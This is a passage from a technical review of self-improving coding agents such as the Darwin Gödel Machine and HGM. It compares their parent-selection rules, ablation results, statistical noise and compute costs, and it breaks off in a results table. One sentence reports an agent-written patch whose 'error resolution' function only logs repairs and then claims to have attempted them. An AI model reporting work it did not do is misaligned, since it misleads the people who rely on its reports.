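GMP is the expected final reward if the search edits a now and follows policy π until the budget runs out. In reinforcement learning, this is called an action value, or Q. CMP is the same expectation with the final pick limited to a's clade. If GMP were known, it would be the natural guide for choosing a parent, but Wang and colleagues consider it too broad to work with in practice, partly because an edit to one version can produce information that helps another.

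Their Theorem 1 is that knowing the true CMP of each version is enough to act as a Gödel machine would, under four assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts.
- Trials are repeatable, so a version's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what ran before. Random variation between runs is allowed.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Each edit costs exactly one unit of budget.

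The appendix adds that the machine knows the utility function and that the budget is finite and known. The proof then takes a few steps:

1. The machine holds a parent and its child. It either accepts the child as the new parent or keeps the old one.
2. The chosen version edits itself. The result becomes the new child, and the budget falls by one.
3. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of the two versions it holds at that point.
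4. If the machine chooses version a at some step, from then on it can hold only a and descendants of a. The agent it finally returns must therefore come from a's clade.
5. The expected quality of the agent picked from a's clade is thus the expected quality of the final agent, so CMP equals Q. Choosing the higher CMP means choosing the better action. In a tie, the machine keeps the parent, just as Schmidhuber's strict inequality requires.

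For example, suppose one edit remains. Parent X passes 60% of tasks, and no edit would improve it. Its child Y passes 50%, but an edit to Y has a 30% chance of producing a version that passes 70% and otherwise leaves Y at 50%. If the machine keeps X, the final agent passes 60%. If it accepts Y, X is no longer available, so the final agent passes 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56% on average. These are also the two CMP values, so keeping X is the correct choice.

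### How far the theorem reaches

HGM's actual search keeps X, so it can edit Y and still return X if the edit fails. Editing Y is therefore worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 60 = 63%, which is Y's GMP, while editing X is still worth 60%. But CMP remains 56% for Y and 60% for X, so a search guided by perfect knowledge of CMP would edit X, the wrong version. The proof depends on step 4, which fails when there is an archive because the search can go back to versions outside the clade. In this example, a search guided by CMP also passes over a weak but promising version, the kind an archive is supposed to protect.

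A version's CMP also depends on the policy the search follows afterwards. Take version R again, and suppose each edit has a one-in-ten chance of adding the selector and no other edit changes R's score. If the search edits R once and then returns to greedy hill-climbing, R's CMP is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 36 ≈ 38%. If it tries up to 20 edits on R, the chance of success rises to 88% and the CMP to about 53%. A search therefore can't measure a version's CMP under one rule and reuse it under another.

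The theorem gives the machine every version's utility, so testing is unnecessary and edits use up the budget. Wang and colleagues instead limited the number of tests in their main comparison. Much of HGM's design deals with uncertainty about pass rates, which the theorem excludes.

The theorem also does not cover the pooled rate that HGM uses in place of CMP, which can undervalue a clade with one excellent version. Suppose nine versions in a clade pass 40% of their tasks, a tenth passes 70%, and each has had ten tests. The pooled rate is 43%, so the clade ranks below one in which every version passes 50%. HGM helps by giving strong versions extra tests, but if the other nine stayed at ten tests each, the tenth would need more than 45 in total to lift the pooled rate above 50%.

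For an untested version, HGM's draw is centred on 50%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* proves that this draw has the same distribution whatever the edit changed, so a careful bug fix and a pointless rewrite are equally likely to be selected. In that paper's own experiments, only tested versions are included in the draw.

The text of an edit holds some information about its value. The same paper proposes a linear formula that scores edits before they are run, using the parent's pass rate and eight numbers that summarise the code change. On edits left out of the fitting, the formula's ranking correlated with the measured ranking at between 0.18 and 0.34. This correlation is weak, and part of it may come from the parent's pass rate, but HGM's draw for an untested child uses neither the pass rate nor the code summary.

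### Edits as slot machines

HGM's rule for when to edit is based on bandit problems. In the usual version of these problems, each new machine's payout rate is drawn independently from the same fixed pool.

If edits worked this way, the choice of parent would make no difference, because every version would have equally good children on average. The theory is useful for dividing a budget between edits and tests, but not for choosing which version to edit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these models leave out the tree structure and the dependence of children on their parents. They also do not derive their exponent of 0.6 for trees.

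Related theories fit imperfectly as well. Best-arm identification methods are designed to make a good final choice under a fixed budget, but they assume that all the options exist from the start. Monte Carlo tree search adds options as it runs, but it is usually designed to achieve a high total reward during the search. Thompson sampling was also designed for total reward, and its standard form assumes that each option has a fixed success rate, whereas a clade's rate changes whenever an edit adds a much better or worse child. The mathematical guarantees for bandits therefore do not automatically apply to HGM, though it may still work well.

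### A simulated search

In a simulation, researchers can know the landscape (the map from versions to pass rates) exactly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a simulation in *Mendel Gödel Machine* to compare their system, MGM, with simplified versions of the DGM and HGM. MGM chooses parents as HGM does but gives the editing model more evidence. The model may see two runs by the same version on different tasks, or runs by two versions from different branches on the same task, instead of a single failed run.

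In the simulation, an agent is a list of 100 parts, each right or wrong. Each of 200 tasks depends on five parts, and the agent passes only if all five are right. With d wrong parts, the chance of passing a task is

((100 − d) / 100)^5,

which is 59% for ten wrong parts, 33% for 20, 8% for 40 and 0.03% for 80. The simulated searches started from each of these four levels. An ordinary edit had a fix probability of 0.25 and a 0.05 probability of breaking something that was right. Each test or edit cost one unit of a 500-unit budget, and Liu and colleagues repeated every search with 100 random seeds.

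The argument for comparisons is that they narrow down which part is at fault. One failed task leaves five parts that might be wrong. If two failed tasks share a fault, it must be in a part they have in common, and they have 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16 such parts on average. The simulation multiplied the fix probability of MGM's comparative edits by 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

Whenever the multiplier was above 1, MGM finished with fewer wrong parts than both DGM and HGM, at all four starting levels. At a multiplier of 1, it performed like HGM, as expected, because its edits are then no better than HGM's. This confirms that MGM's lead comes from the quality of its edits. Liu and colleagues plot the results for DGM and HGM but give no figures for the gap between them.

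Even a large gap would reveal little about the real selection rules. The simulated DGM has a population of five versions, tests each one ten times per generation, and uses a selection fraction of 0.4, which presumably means that the top two produce the next generation. It lacks the real DGM's defining feature, a growing archive in which every working version stays eligible. The simulated HGM uses thresholds to decide when to edit, requiring at least three tests and allowing at most 20 before an edit. Liu and colleagues also score each search by the best version it currently holds, whether or not the tests would have identified it, so a version that tested well by luck cannot be mistaken for the best one in the final result.

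The landscape also has no stepping stones. Fixing a part never lowers the pass rate, and every imperfect agent is one fix away from a better one, so there are no local optima. The version with the highest true pass rate also has the fewest parts left to fix, so a greedy search with accurate scores would always pick the right parent. Keeping other versions can help only by protecting against noisy scores, such as when a lucky score briefly puts a worse version in the lead.

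With 80 wrong parts, the expected number of passes across all 200 tasks is about 0.06, so nearly every version scores zero, and a version with a few more parts fixed looks no better than its parent. On such a plateau, no rule based on pass rates can do much better than choosing at random. This differs from a deceptive problem, where following higher scores leads the search away from the best versions.

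Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the complexity of real scaffolds. To test whether an archive helps, the model would need pairs of parts, like the retry loop and the selector, where getting one right lowers the pass rate until the other is right too. Running the actual selection rules with different numbers of these pairs would show how common they must be before an archive beats greedy hill-climbing within 80 edits.

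## Experiments that change only the selection rule

The most direct way to compare selection rules is to run the same self-improving agent several times and change only how it picks parents. Few researchers have done this with coding agents because a single search can cost thousands of dollars. The main results come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared the DGM with greedy and latest-only versions of the same system.

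### The Darwin Gödel Machine under three rules

The experiments compared the DGM with three other searches. One was greedy, one was latest-only, and the third kept the archive and the DGM's selection rule but had the starting agent write every edit, so it could not benefit from better editors. Each search ran for 80 iterations and made one edit per iteration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents when they wrote edits and during SWE-bench tests, while the cheaper o3-mini powered them during Polyglot tests.

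| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| DGM (archive) | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| Latest-only | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Archive, fixed modifying agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

The contrast most often quoted from this study is 50% against 23%. The 23% comes from the latest-only search, which cannot go back when an edit makes the agent worse. Zhang and colleagues call this search "DGM without open-ended exploration", which makes it sound like ordinary hill-climbing. They report the greedy result only in an appendix. It is missing from their abstract at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and from *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the announcement by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system. Sakana AI nevertheless argues there that simpler hill-climbing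 might have discarded some of the weak ancestors that led to breakthroughs.

Greedy search, which returns to the best version instead of continuing from the newest, raised the final SWE-bench score by 16.7 points. Spreading edits across the archive added the other 10.3 points of the 27-point gap. On Polyglot, the same two changes added 16 and 8 points. Greedy search achieved about two-thirds of the DGM's improvement over the starting agent on both benchmarks.

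Zhang and colleagues describe their greedy search as a replication of SICA's approach, but it lacks two of SICA's features. It ranks versions by score alone, ignoring cost and time, and the prompt for the model that proposes edits contains no record of the parent's earlier children. The DGM lacks this record too, but the record matters more in a greedy search. Until a new version beats the best one, a greedy search may edit the same code dozens of times in a row, with only the choice of failed task and the model's randomness to vary the edits. The greedy search might have done better with this record.

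The DGM also produced more working children. On SWE-bench, 41 of its 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 in both the latest-only search and the search with a fixed modifying agent. This is probably because better editors made the DGM's later edits. The fixed search used the starting agent for every edit, and the latest-only search never improved much on that agent, which would explain why their shares match. Because only 26 of its children worked, the latest-only search's final version was at most 26 edits away from the starting agent, although the rule allows 80.

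Keeping the modifying agent fixed lowered the DGM's score by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, slightly more than switching to greedy selection did. The selection rule therefore seems to matter about as much as letting the agent use its own improvements when it edits itself.

### How much of the gap could be luck

Some of the difference between two final scores comes from the choice of test tasks. The SWE-bench scores of 50.0%, 39.0% and 23.0% correspond to 100, 78 and 46 passes out of 200. No whole number of passes out of 60 or 200 gives the greedy score of 39.7%, though 79 out of 199 would. If the final agents from the DGM and the greedy search were both scored on about 200 tasks, and their results correlate at 0.5 as assumed earlier, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points. The 10.3-point gap is about three times that, so the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain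 it.

The Polyglot result is much weaker. The DGM's best agent passed 19 of 50 tasks, and the greedy search's best agent passed 15. On the same assumption, the standard error is 6.7 points, so chance could easily explain the 8-point gap.

Searches that use the same rule also differ from run to run. A lucky early edit can give every later version a better starting point. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, with a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The only three scores on 50 tasks that fit these figures are 38%, 42% and 42%, so the DGM's score in the main comparison may have been the lowest of the three. They report no repeat runs for the greedy search, the latest-only search or the search with a fixed modifying agent, and none for any search on SWE-bench.

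If greedy searches vary as little as these three DGM runs, a greedy score of 30% would be four standard errors below the DGM's mean. But three runs are too few to measure the spread well, and a t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.06. Greedy searches may also vary more than DGM runs, because they put nearly all their edits into one lineage.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found a wider spread for a similar system, HyperAgents, which also selects parents from an archive. They ran it five times on the same 50 Polyglot tasks, using the same models as in the DGM study and again allowing 80 iterations. The median final score was 34%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 38%.

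This interval comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing five results at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and recording the median of each draw. With so few runs, the highest result is the median in about 6% of draws, which is enough to put the upper end of a 95% interval there. The lower end is the lowest result for the same reason. The five runs therefore ranged from 30% to 38%, a spread as wide as the gap between the DGM and greedy search. HyperAgents' worst run did no better than the one greedy run.

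Another Polyglot result suggests that luck might account for the 8-point gap between the DGM and greedy search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 32.0% and the DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 33.3%. The new scaffold had done little for Claude, the model that wrote the edits. Yet the DGM finished 10 points ahead of the search in which the starting agent made every edit. The scaffold may have helped Claude with self-modification in ways that Polyglot doesn't measure. If it didn't, much of the 10-point gap was probably luck.

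The 50-task scores probably also overstate how much the agents improved, since the search used those tasks to choose the best agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM improved from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the 50-task subset. The greedy search's 30.0% comes from the subset, so it can't be compared directly with the DGM's 30.7%.

### Equal numbers of edits, unequal costs

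All four searches made 80 edits but used different amounts of compute. The table shows each search's gain on SWE-bench alongside Zhang and colleagues' estimate of its cost. They give no estimate for the greedy search.

| Search | Gain from 20% | Estimated cost | Cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 30.0 points | $22,000 | $730 |
| Archive, fixed modifying agent | 19.0 points | $10,000 | $530 |
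| Latest-only | 3.0 points | $10,000 | $3,300 |
| Greedy | 19.7 points | not given | $730 if it cost $14,400 |

Testing probably accounts for much of the $12,000 difference in cost. At $350 to test each child on 60 tasks, the DGM's 41 working children cost about $14,400 to test, while the 26 in each of the cheaper searches cost about $9,100, a difference of more than $5,000.

Strong versions also ran more tasks. A version that qualified for the 200-task test had to run 140 more, which would cost about $800 at the same rate. Eight such tests would account for most of the remaining difference. Better agents can also cost more per task. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent may write several patches for one bug and choose among them. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents scored worse than cheaper ones.

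By the same figures, the greedy search would have cost roughly $10,000 to $15,300 if between 26 and 41 of its children worked. This includes $9,100 to $14,400 for the 60-task tests, plus about $900 for edits and everything else, the amount left in the latest-only search after testing its working children. The greedy search gained more points per dollar than the DGM if its total cost was below $14,400, so it probably did at least as well by this measure.

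But cost per point favours searches that stop early, because the first improvements are usually the easiest. Spending another $12,000 on the search with a fixed modifying agent might have added very little. A fairer test would compare the best agent each search found after spending the same amount.

At an even rate of spending, $10,000 would have paid for the DGM's first 36 edits, and it probably paid for more because early versions were cheaper to test. But the winning agent, which scored 50%, descends from a version from iteration 56, so it did not exist until after that, when the DGM had probably spent more than $10,000. The DGM's lead over the cheaper searches at $10,000 must therefore have been smaller than the final scores suggest, and it may not have had one.

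Zhang and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that a more expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stalls. This is a good argument against the latest-only search, which gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. It also has some force against the search with a fixed modifying agent, whose gains soon tapered off. It is harder to apply to the greedy search, because Zhang and colleagues report only its final scores, which don't show whether the search had stalled. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether a longer DGM run would have kept improving.

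The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) paper adds that its approach should become cheaper as models improve and prices fall. Cheaper tests would let every search run longer, including the greedy one. Longer runs would favour the DGM if greedy search gets stuck, but they could let greedy search catch up if it is only slower.

### Removing the archive from HyperAgents

The *Hyperagents* paper, first released in March 2026, includes another archive ablation, with five runs of every method. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of task outside ordinary software engineering. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The final test used 100 papers that did not appear in the search. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The robot had to walk forward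 during the search and raise its torso as high as possible in the final test.

Each search ran for 100 iterations on both tasks at once, choosing parents by their average performance. In the version without an archive, every new agent replaced its predecessor and automatically became the next parent. Like the DGM's 50-against-23 comparison, the study therefore tests an archive against keeping only the latest version. It has no greedy baseline, so it doesn't test whether an archive beats keeping the best version.

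The table gives the median of five runs, with the 95% interval in brackets. As on Polyglot, each interval runs from the worst result to the best.

| Search | Paper review, accuracy | Robotics, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents (archive) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Latest-only | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Archive, fixed modifying agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

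On both tasks, the worst run with an archive beat the best latest-only run. If the two rules were equally good, two groups of five runs would show no overlap on a given task only about once in 126 tries. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for each task, using a test that compares the runs in pairs. These results are much firmer evidence against the latest-only rule than the single runs in the DGM study.

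On the paper-review task, the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, though the underlying model may already have been able to judge papers. A median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five latest-only searches also ended with an agent that scored zero, most likely for the same reason. The best latest-only run had an accuracy of 0.560, only slightly better than the 0.5 or so expected from guessing. HyperAgents reached 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an AI reviewer that other researchers had built by hand.

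In robotics, the best latest-only run scored 0.348, the same as a simple reward function that increases with the height of the robot's torso. A robot trained on that function learns to stand as tall as it can. To score higher, it has to jump, which requires lowering its body first. HyperAgents' final agents nearly always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump.

The staged testing especially penalized the latest-only search, which cannot return to an earlier version. A version had to judge at least one of ten papers correctly and write at least one reward function that scored above zero. If it failed either check, it received zero on all the remaining tasks in both areas. One edit that broke the output format for paper review could therefore wipe out progress in robotics as well. A greedy search would have returned to the last good version. Much of HyperAgents' lead over the latest-only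 search could come from this ability to undo mistakes, with little contribution from stepping stones.

In the full system, the part of the agent that writes edits can read the code and results of all earlier versions. Removing the archive may have deleted these records too. If so, the latest-only search made its edits with less information, and the comparison tests more than the choice of parent.

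The archive alone was not enough. With a fixed modifying agent, HyperAgents had a median of 0.0 on paper review and never exceeded 0.130, even though it kept its archive. In the DGM study, the equivalent search achieved more than half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. One likely reason is that the DGM's handcrafted prompt specified what the starting agent should fix, while HyperAgents' starting agent received only an instruction to modify any part of the code.

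The searches again used unequal amounts of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 100-iteration run of the full system takes about 83.6 million tokens, 33 million for writing edits and the rest for tests. A latest-only search whose versions all failed the first checks would need about 5 million tokens for tests. If its edits used as many tokens as the full system's, it would use about 38 million in total, less than half the full system's total. A larger token budget might not have helped, since the search had already used all 100 edits.

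### Always improving the best prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares three selection rules, giving each the same number of task runs and keeping the rest of the system unchanged. The system improves prompts rather than agents that edit their own code. In each round, a language model reads records of what a prompt got right and wrong and writes a revised prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which prompt to revise, using Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GEPA's own rule picks from a Pareto archive, favouring prompts that lead on many tasks. The greedy rule always revises the prompt with the best average score. Beam search keeps a pool of the four prompts with the best average scores.

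| Rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | +6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | +5.11 |
| Pareto archive | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | +12.44 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and HoVer involves checking claims against retrieved documents. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In PUPA, the system has to get help from an outside model without revealing private information. The Pareto archive did best on all four benchmarks, and its average gain was about twice that of greedy selection.

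Agrawal and colleagues attribute the greedy rule's weaker results to local optima. The greedy search they illustrate found one better prompt straight away, then used up its budget on failed attempts to improve it. This looks like the problem that the DGM's archive is meant to avoid.

On IFBench, the greedy search finished 6.5 points below the starting prompt, which local optima cannot fully explain. The search returns the prompt with the best average on its validation tasks, and the starting prompt is always among the candidates. The returned prompt must therefore have scored at least as well as the starting prompt in validation but worse on the test. This suggests that the archive may help partly by keeping the search from overfitting its validation tasks.

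Beam search did slightly worse than greedy selection despite having four times as many prompts in its pool, so keeping more prompts was not enough. The four prompts with the best averages can all be minor variations on the same idea. A Pareto archive also keeps specialist prompts with low averages.

GEPA explores more narrowly than the DGM because it admits a revised prompt only if it beats its parent on a small batch of tasks. A revision that at first lowers the score would usually be discarded, even if it could lead to better ones later. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for keeping specialists than for keeping every working version.

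Choosing a weak parent is also less risky when searching over prompts than over self-modifying agents. In GEPA, the same model writes the revisions whichever prompt the search selects. A weak self-modifying agent may also be a weak editor, which is a reason to favour high scorers. The kind of task may matter too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface* that existing selection rules picked the most improvable of four agents less often than chance on banking tasks, but more than half the time on coding tasks.

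## Contests between selection rules at a fixed evaluation budget

The DGM experiments gave every search the same number of edits and let the amount of testing vary. When Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and SICA, they instead gave each system 800 task evaluations and let it make as many edits as its own rules allowed.

### HGM against the DGM and SICA

All three searches began with the same agent, which Wang and colleagues took from the DGM's published code with minor changes, so SICA did not start from its own agent. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, the larger of two open-weight Qwen3-Coder models wrote the edits and the smaller one attempted the tasks.

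The table shows the score of the agent that each search returned, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% (24) | – | 20.3% (12) | – |
| SICA | 50.0% (30) | broke down | 25.4% (15) | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% (32) | 1,231 | 27.1% (16) | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% (34) | 517 | 30.5% (18) | 347 |

The Polyglot task counts are inferred from the four percentages, which fit neither 60 tasks nor the full benchmark of 225. The smallest set that fits them has 59 tasks. Liu and colleagues later compared MGM with HGM on what they describe as the same subsets, and their Polyglot percentages also fit 59 tasks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* lists HGM's 30.5% as a score on all 225 tasks, but solving 68 of them would give 30.2% and solving 69 would give 30.7%.

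HGM solved two more tasks than the DGM on each benchmark. It beat SICA by four tasks on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot. If two agents' results on the same tasks correlate at 0.5, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the gap between them is about 6.5 percentage points on the SWE-bench set and 6 on the Polyglot set. HGM's leads over the DGM, 3.3 and 3.4 points, are about half as large. Combining the benchmarks gives a lead of four tasks in 119, or 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.4.

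The three systems finished in the same order on both benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the order is real, since three equally good systems would repeat their order about one time in six.

Wang and colleagues report only one search per system on each benchmark. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* reports repeats of one search with its judge-guided system, SIFT. The first run with o3-mini reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and three more runs ranged from 32.0% to 35.6%. Scores therefore varied by 3.6 points with the same method and settings. That is slightly more than HGM's lead over the DGM, even though SIFT was tested on almost four times as many tasks as those two systems.

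All the scores in the contest also come from the tasks that guided the searches, so luck probably inflated each winner's score. In another SIFT experiment, an apparent gain of five tasks disappeared on retesting. The experiment used TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used for the search, and a search without the judge found an agent that solved 19. When the researchers ran both agents three times on the full benchmark, each averaged 26 of 89. The gains in Wang and colleagues' Polyglot contest were similar in size, at six tasks for HGM, four for the DGM and three for SICA.

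Luck may not have helped all three systems equally. HGM had more versions to choose from than SICA, which created more chances for a lucky score, but it picked its winner by a cautious percentile, while Wang and colleagues picked the other two searches' winners by average score. Retesting the final agents on new tasks would have shown which effect was larger.

### Equal tests, unequal edits

With 800 evaluations, SICA can test 13 versions, while HGM makes about 55, roughly four times as many. The DGM makes between 13 and 80, depending on how many children stop after their first ten tasks. Making more edits is an advantage of HGM's design, but it comes from testing each version less, not from choosing better parents.

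The budget did not count those edits. In the o3-mini setup of *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, writing one edit cost about $0.12, the same as running one Polyglot task, and took 3.6 times as much CPU time. At those rates, HGM's 42 extra edits would add about 5% to the dollar cost of 800 evaluations and nearly 20% to the CPU time. The edits in Wang and colleagues' contest probably cost more relative to the tests, because a much larger model wrote them.

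Edits can also differ in how much work they involve. Wang and colleagues describe an HGM agent that had rewritten itself to make several rounds of changes in each self-modification step instead of one. A budget that counts only task evaluations omits these extra rounds. The extra rounds may not always accomplish much, though. Wang and colleagues' printed patch adds an "error resolution" function to this loop, but the function only logs the repairs it would make and then reports that it has attempted them.

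SICA's SWE-bench search broke down after 360 evaluations, or 45% of its budget. Its requests to the language model had become longer than the model could accept, and they kept failing with the same error. The growing history that SICA gives its editing agent may have made the requests too long, though Wang and colleagues do not say so.

At 60 tasks per version, 360 evaluations cover the starting agent and five edits. SICA had gained six tasks by then, or 1.7 per 100 evaluations. Over their full budgets, HGM gained 1.25 tasks per 100 evaluations and the DGM gained 1.0. SICA's higher rate may only mean that early gains are easier. On Polyglot, where SICA used its full budget, it gained about 0.4 tasks per 100 evaluations, compared with 0.5 for the DGM and 0.75 for HGM. SICA's 50.0% is the score of an unfinished greedy search, and its score at the full budget is unknown.

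### Where the CPU-hours went

HGM's advantage looks much larger when measured in machine time. The table shows how many percentage points each system gained per 100 CPU-hours.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | – | 0.9 |
| DGM | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| HGM | 3.2 | 2.9 |

On Polyglot, the DGM's final agent solved one more task than SICA's for the same number of tests, but SICA gained three times as much per CPU-hour. The comparison between greedy search and an archive therefore depends on whether compute is measured in tests or CPU-hours.

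But these figures count reserved processors, including idle ones. The DGM's Polyglot search used 2,385 CPU-hours for 800 evaluations, or about three hours each. Wang and colleagues limited every agent run to one hour. Even if all 800 tests and 80 edits had taken the full hour on one processor each, they would have used only 880 CPU-hours. On that assumption, at least 60% of the reserved time was not spent running agents. Most likely, processors were waiting for the slowest run in a batch to finish.

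HGM starts a new step whenever a processor becomes free, and its Polyglot search used only 26 minutes per evaluation. A DGM search could use the same scheduling without clades, drawing each parent from its archive based on the scores available at the time.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* supports this explanation with measurements of a different system, SIFT. Averaged over five runs, most of SIFT's speed-up came from running edits and tests asynchronously. A smaller part came from using the judge's ranking to let versions become parents before their tests had finished. HGM's lead in CPU-hours is useful for deciding which system to run, but it provides very little evidence about which parents a search should choose.

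Dollar costs would be less sensitive to idle processors. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments, including all three systems, but do not report the cost of each system.

The SIFT paper compares its system with HGM's published result on Polyglot. SIFT scored 31.1% using 224 CPU-hours, and HGM scored 30.5% using 347. SIFT's score comes from all 225 tasks, while HGM's appears to come from 59. The paper limits SIFT to 30 edits to match HGM's 800 evaluations, but each resulting agent that passes a four-task check can be tested on 50 more tasks, so the search could use up to 1,620 evaluations. SIFT also used a judge model much larger than the model that solved the tasks. Given these differences, the 0.6-point gap does not show which system searches better.

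### What the contest leaves mixed together

HGM differs from the DGM in how it chooses parents, schedules edits and tests, and picks the final agent. Any of these differences could account for two extra tasks. Neither the preprint nor the conference version includes an experiment that removes only pooling from HGM.

Such an experiment would require little new code. HGM already draws from each version's own passes and failures when it chooses what to test next. Using the same draw to choose parents would give a variant of HGM without clades that keeps the same tests, timing and final selection. If this variant did as well as the original, the benefit would have to come from HGM's scheduling.

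Pooling may also matter more in HGM than elsewhere, because HGM tests each version on only a few randomly drawn tasks. SIFT objects that a version can then score well just because it received easy tasks, and uses a fixed set of tasks instead. Pooling averages out some of that luck, so part of its benefit may come from reducing noise that HGM's own testing creates. A search that tests every version on the same 60 tasks would have less of this noise for pooling to reduce.

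### HGM with ten times the budget

Wang and colleagues also ran HGM for 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, again using GPT-5 mini to solve them. They removed the file editor from the starting agent, leaving only the shell, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. The starting agent solved 266 tasks (53.2%), and the final agent solved 307 (61.4%). Under HGM's growth rule, a search of this length makes about 220 versions and tests each one an average of 36 times.

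The search selected this agent on the same 500 tasks, but selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain of 8.2 points. The budget was enough to run at most 16 versions on all 500 tasks. If 16 equally good versions had each been run on the full set, the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured would inflate the best score by about three points.

A test on SWE-bench Lite gives better evidence that the gain is real. Of its 300 tasks, 207 do not appear in SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues compared the starting and final agents with SWE-agent, a coding agent designed by people, running all three on GPT-5 mini.

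| Agent with GPT-5 mini | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HGM's starting agent | 34.8% (72) | 44.0% (132) |
| HGM's final agent | 40.1% (83) | 49.0% (147) |
| SWE-agent | 39.6% (82) | 47.6% (143) |

The final agent solved 11 more unseen tasks than the starting agent, a gain of 5.3 points. Subtracting the unseen tasks from the totals shows that the number solved among the 93 tasks used in the search rose from 60 to 64, a gain of 4.3 points. If the search had mainly fitted its scaffold to particular tasks, the gain should have been larger on those 93. But the standard error of the gain on unseen tasks is about 3.4 points, so its exact size is uncertain.

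HGM's agent beat SWE-agent by one unseen task, which is effectively a tie. Matching a well-known human design is still a considerable achievement for an agent that started with only a shell. Wang and colleagues then replaced GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 and compared the result with the leaderboard's best checked entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved 48.3% of the unseen tasks. HGM's agent solved 47.8% according to the preprint (one task fewer) and 48.8% according to the conference paper (one task more). Because the two agents used different language models, this comparison does not isolate the quality of the scaffold.

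The conference paper adds a result on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a more recent set of tasks that reduces the risk of memorised answers. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, HGM's agent solved 27.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. Wang and colleagues give no score for the starting agent on these tasks, so it is unknown how much the search contributed.

HGM's 8,000-evaluation run has no matching DGM or SICA run. It is good evidence that HGM can find improvements that carry over to new tasks, but not that another selection rule would have found fewer. A comparison at this scale would be especially informative because greedy search should have the most trouble with local optima late in a long run.

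### A contest with twelve runs per method

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) corrects two weaknesses of the HGM contest by running every method 12 times in each setting and scoring the final agents on held-out tasks. It used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and two benchmarks, Polyglot and HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems).

The agents are much simpler than the DGM's. Each scaffold is just a prompt and a short loop: the model writes a solution, the loop checks it against the unit tests, and after a failure the model gets one more try. The language model writes every edit from a short instruction, so a version that solves more tasks is probably no better at editing itself. This removes one reason to prefer strong parents and one kind of hidden potential that a clade's results might reveal.

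The researchers set aside 48 HumanEval+ tasks or 64 Polyglot tasks to steer each search, and kept 100 or 145 for the final score. They compared three methods:

- **HGM-style selection** draws parents as HGM does, except that the multiplier τ stays at 1 and every child takes all the steering tasks.
- **The parent-score rule** keeps the four best versions, collects eight proposed edits to them and makes the one whose parent scored highest.
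- **The readout** uses the same archive and also collects eight proposals, but ranks them with the linear formula described earlier, which also takes account of the code change.

Every method returns the version that solved the most steering tasks. The table gives held-out scores as means and standard deviations over 12 runs. "Best calibration edit" is the highest-scoring of the 96 edits that the researchers tested to fit the formula.

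| Method | Claude, HumanEval+ | Claude, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent (root) | 82.3 ± 2.2 | 57.4 ± 2.8 | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 22.0 ± 2.5 |
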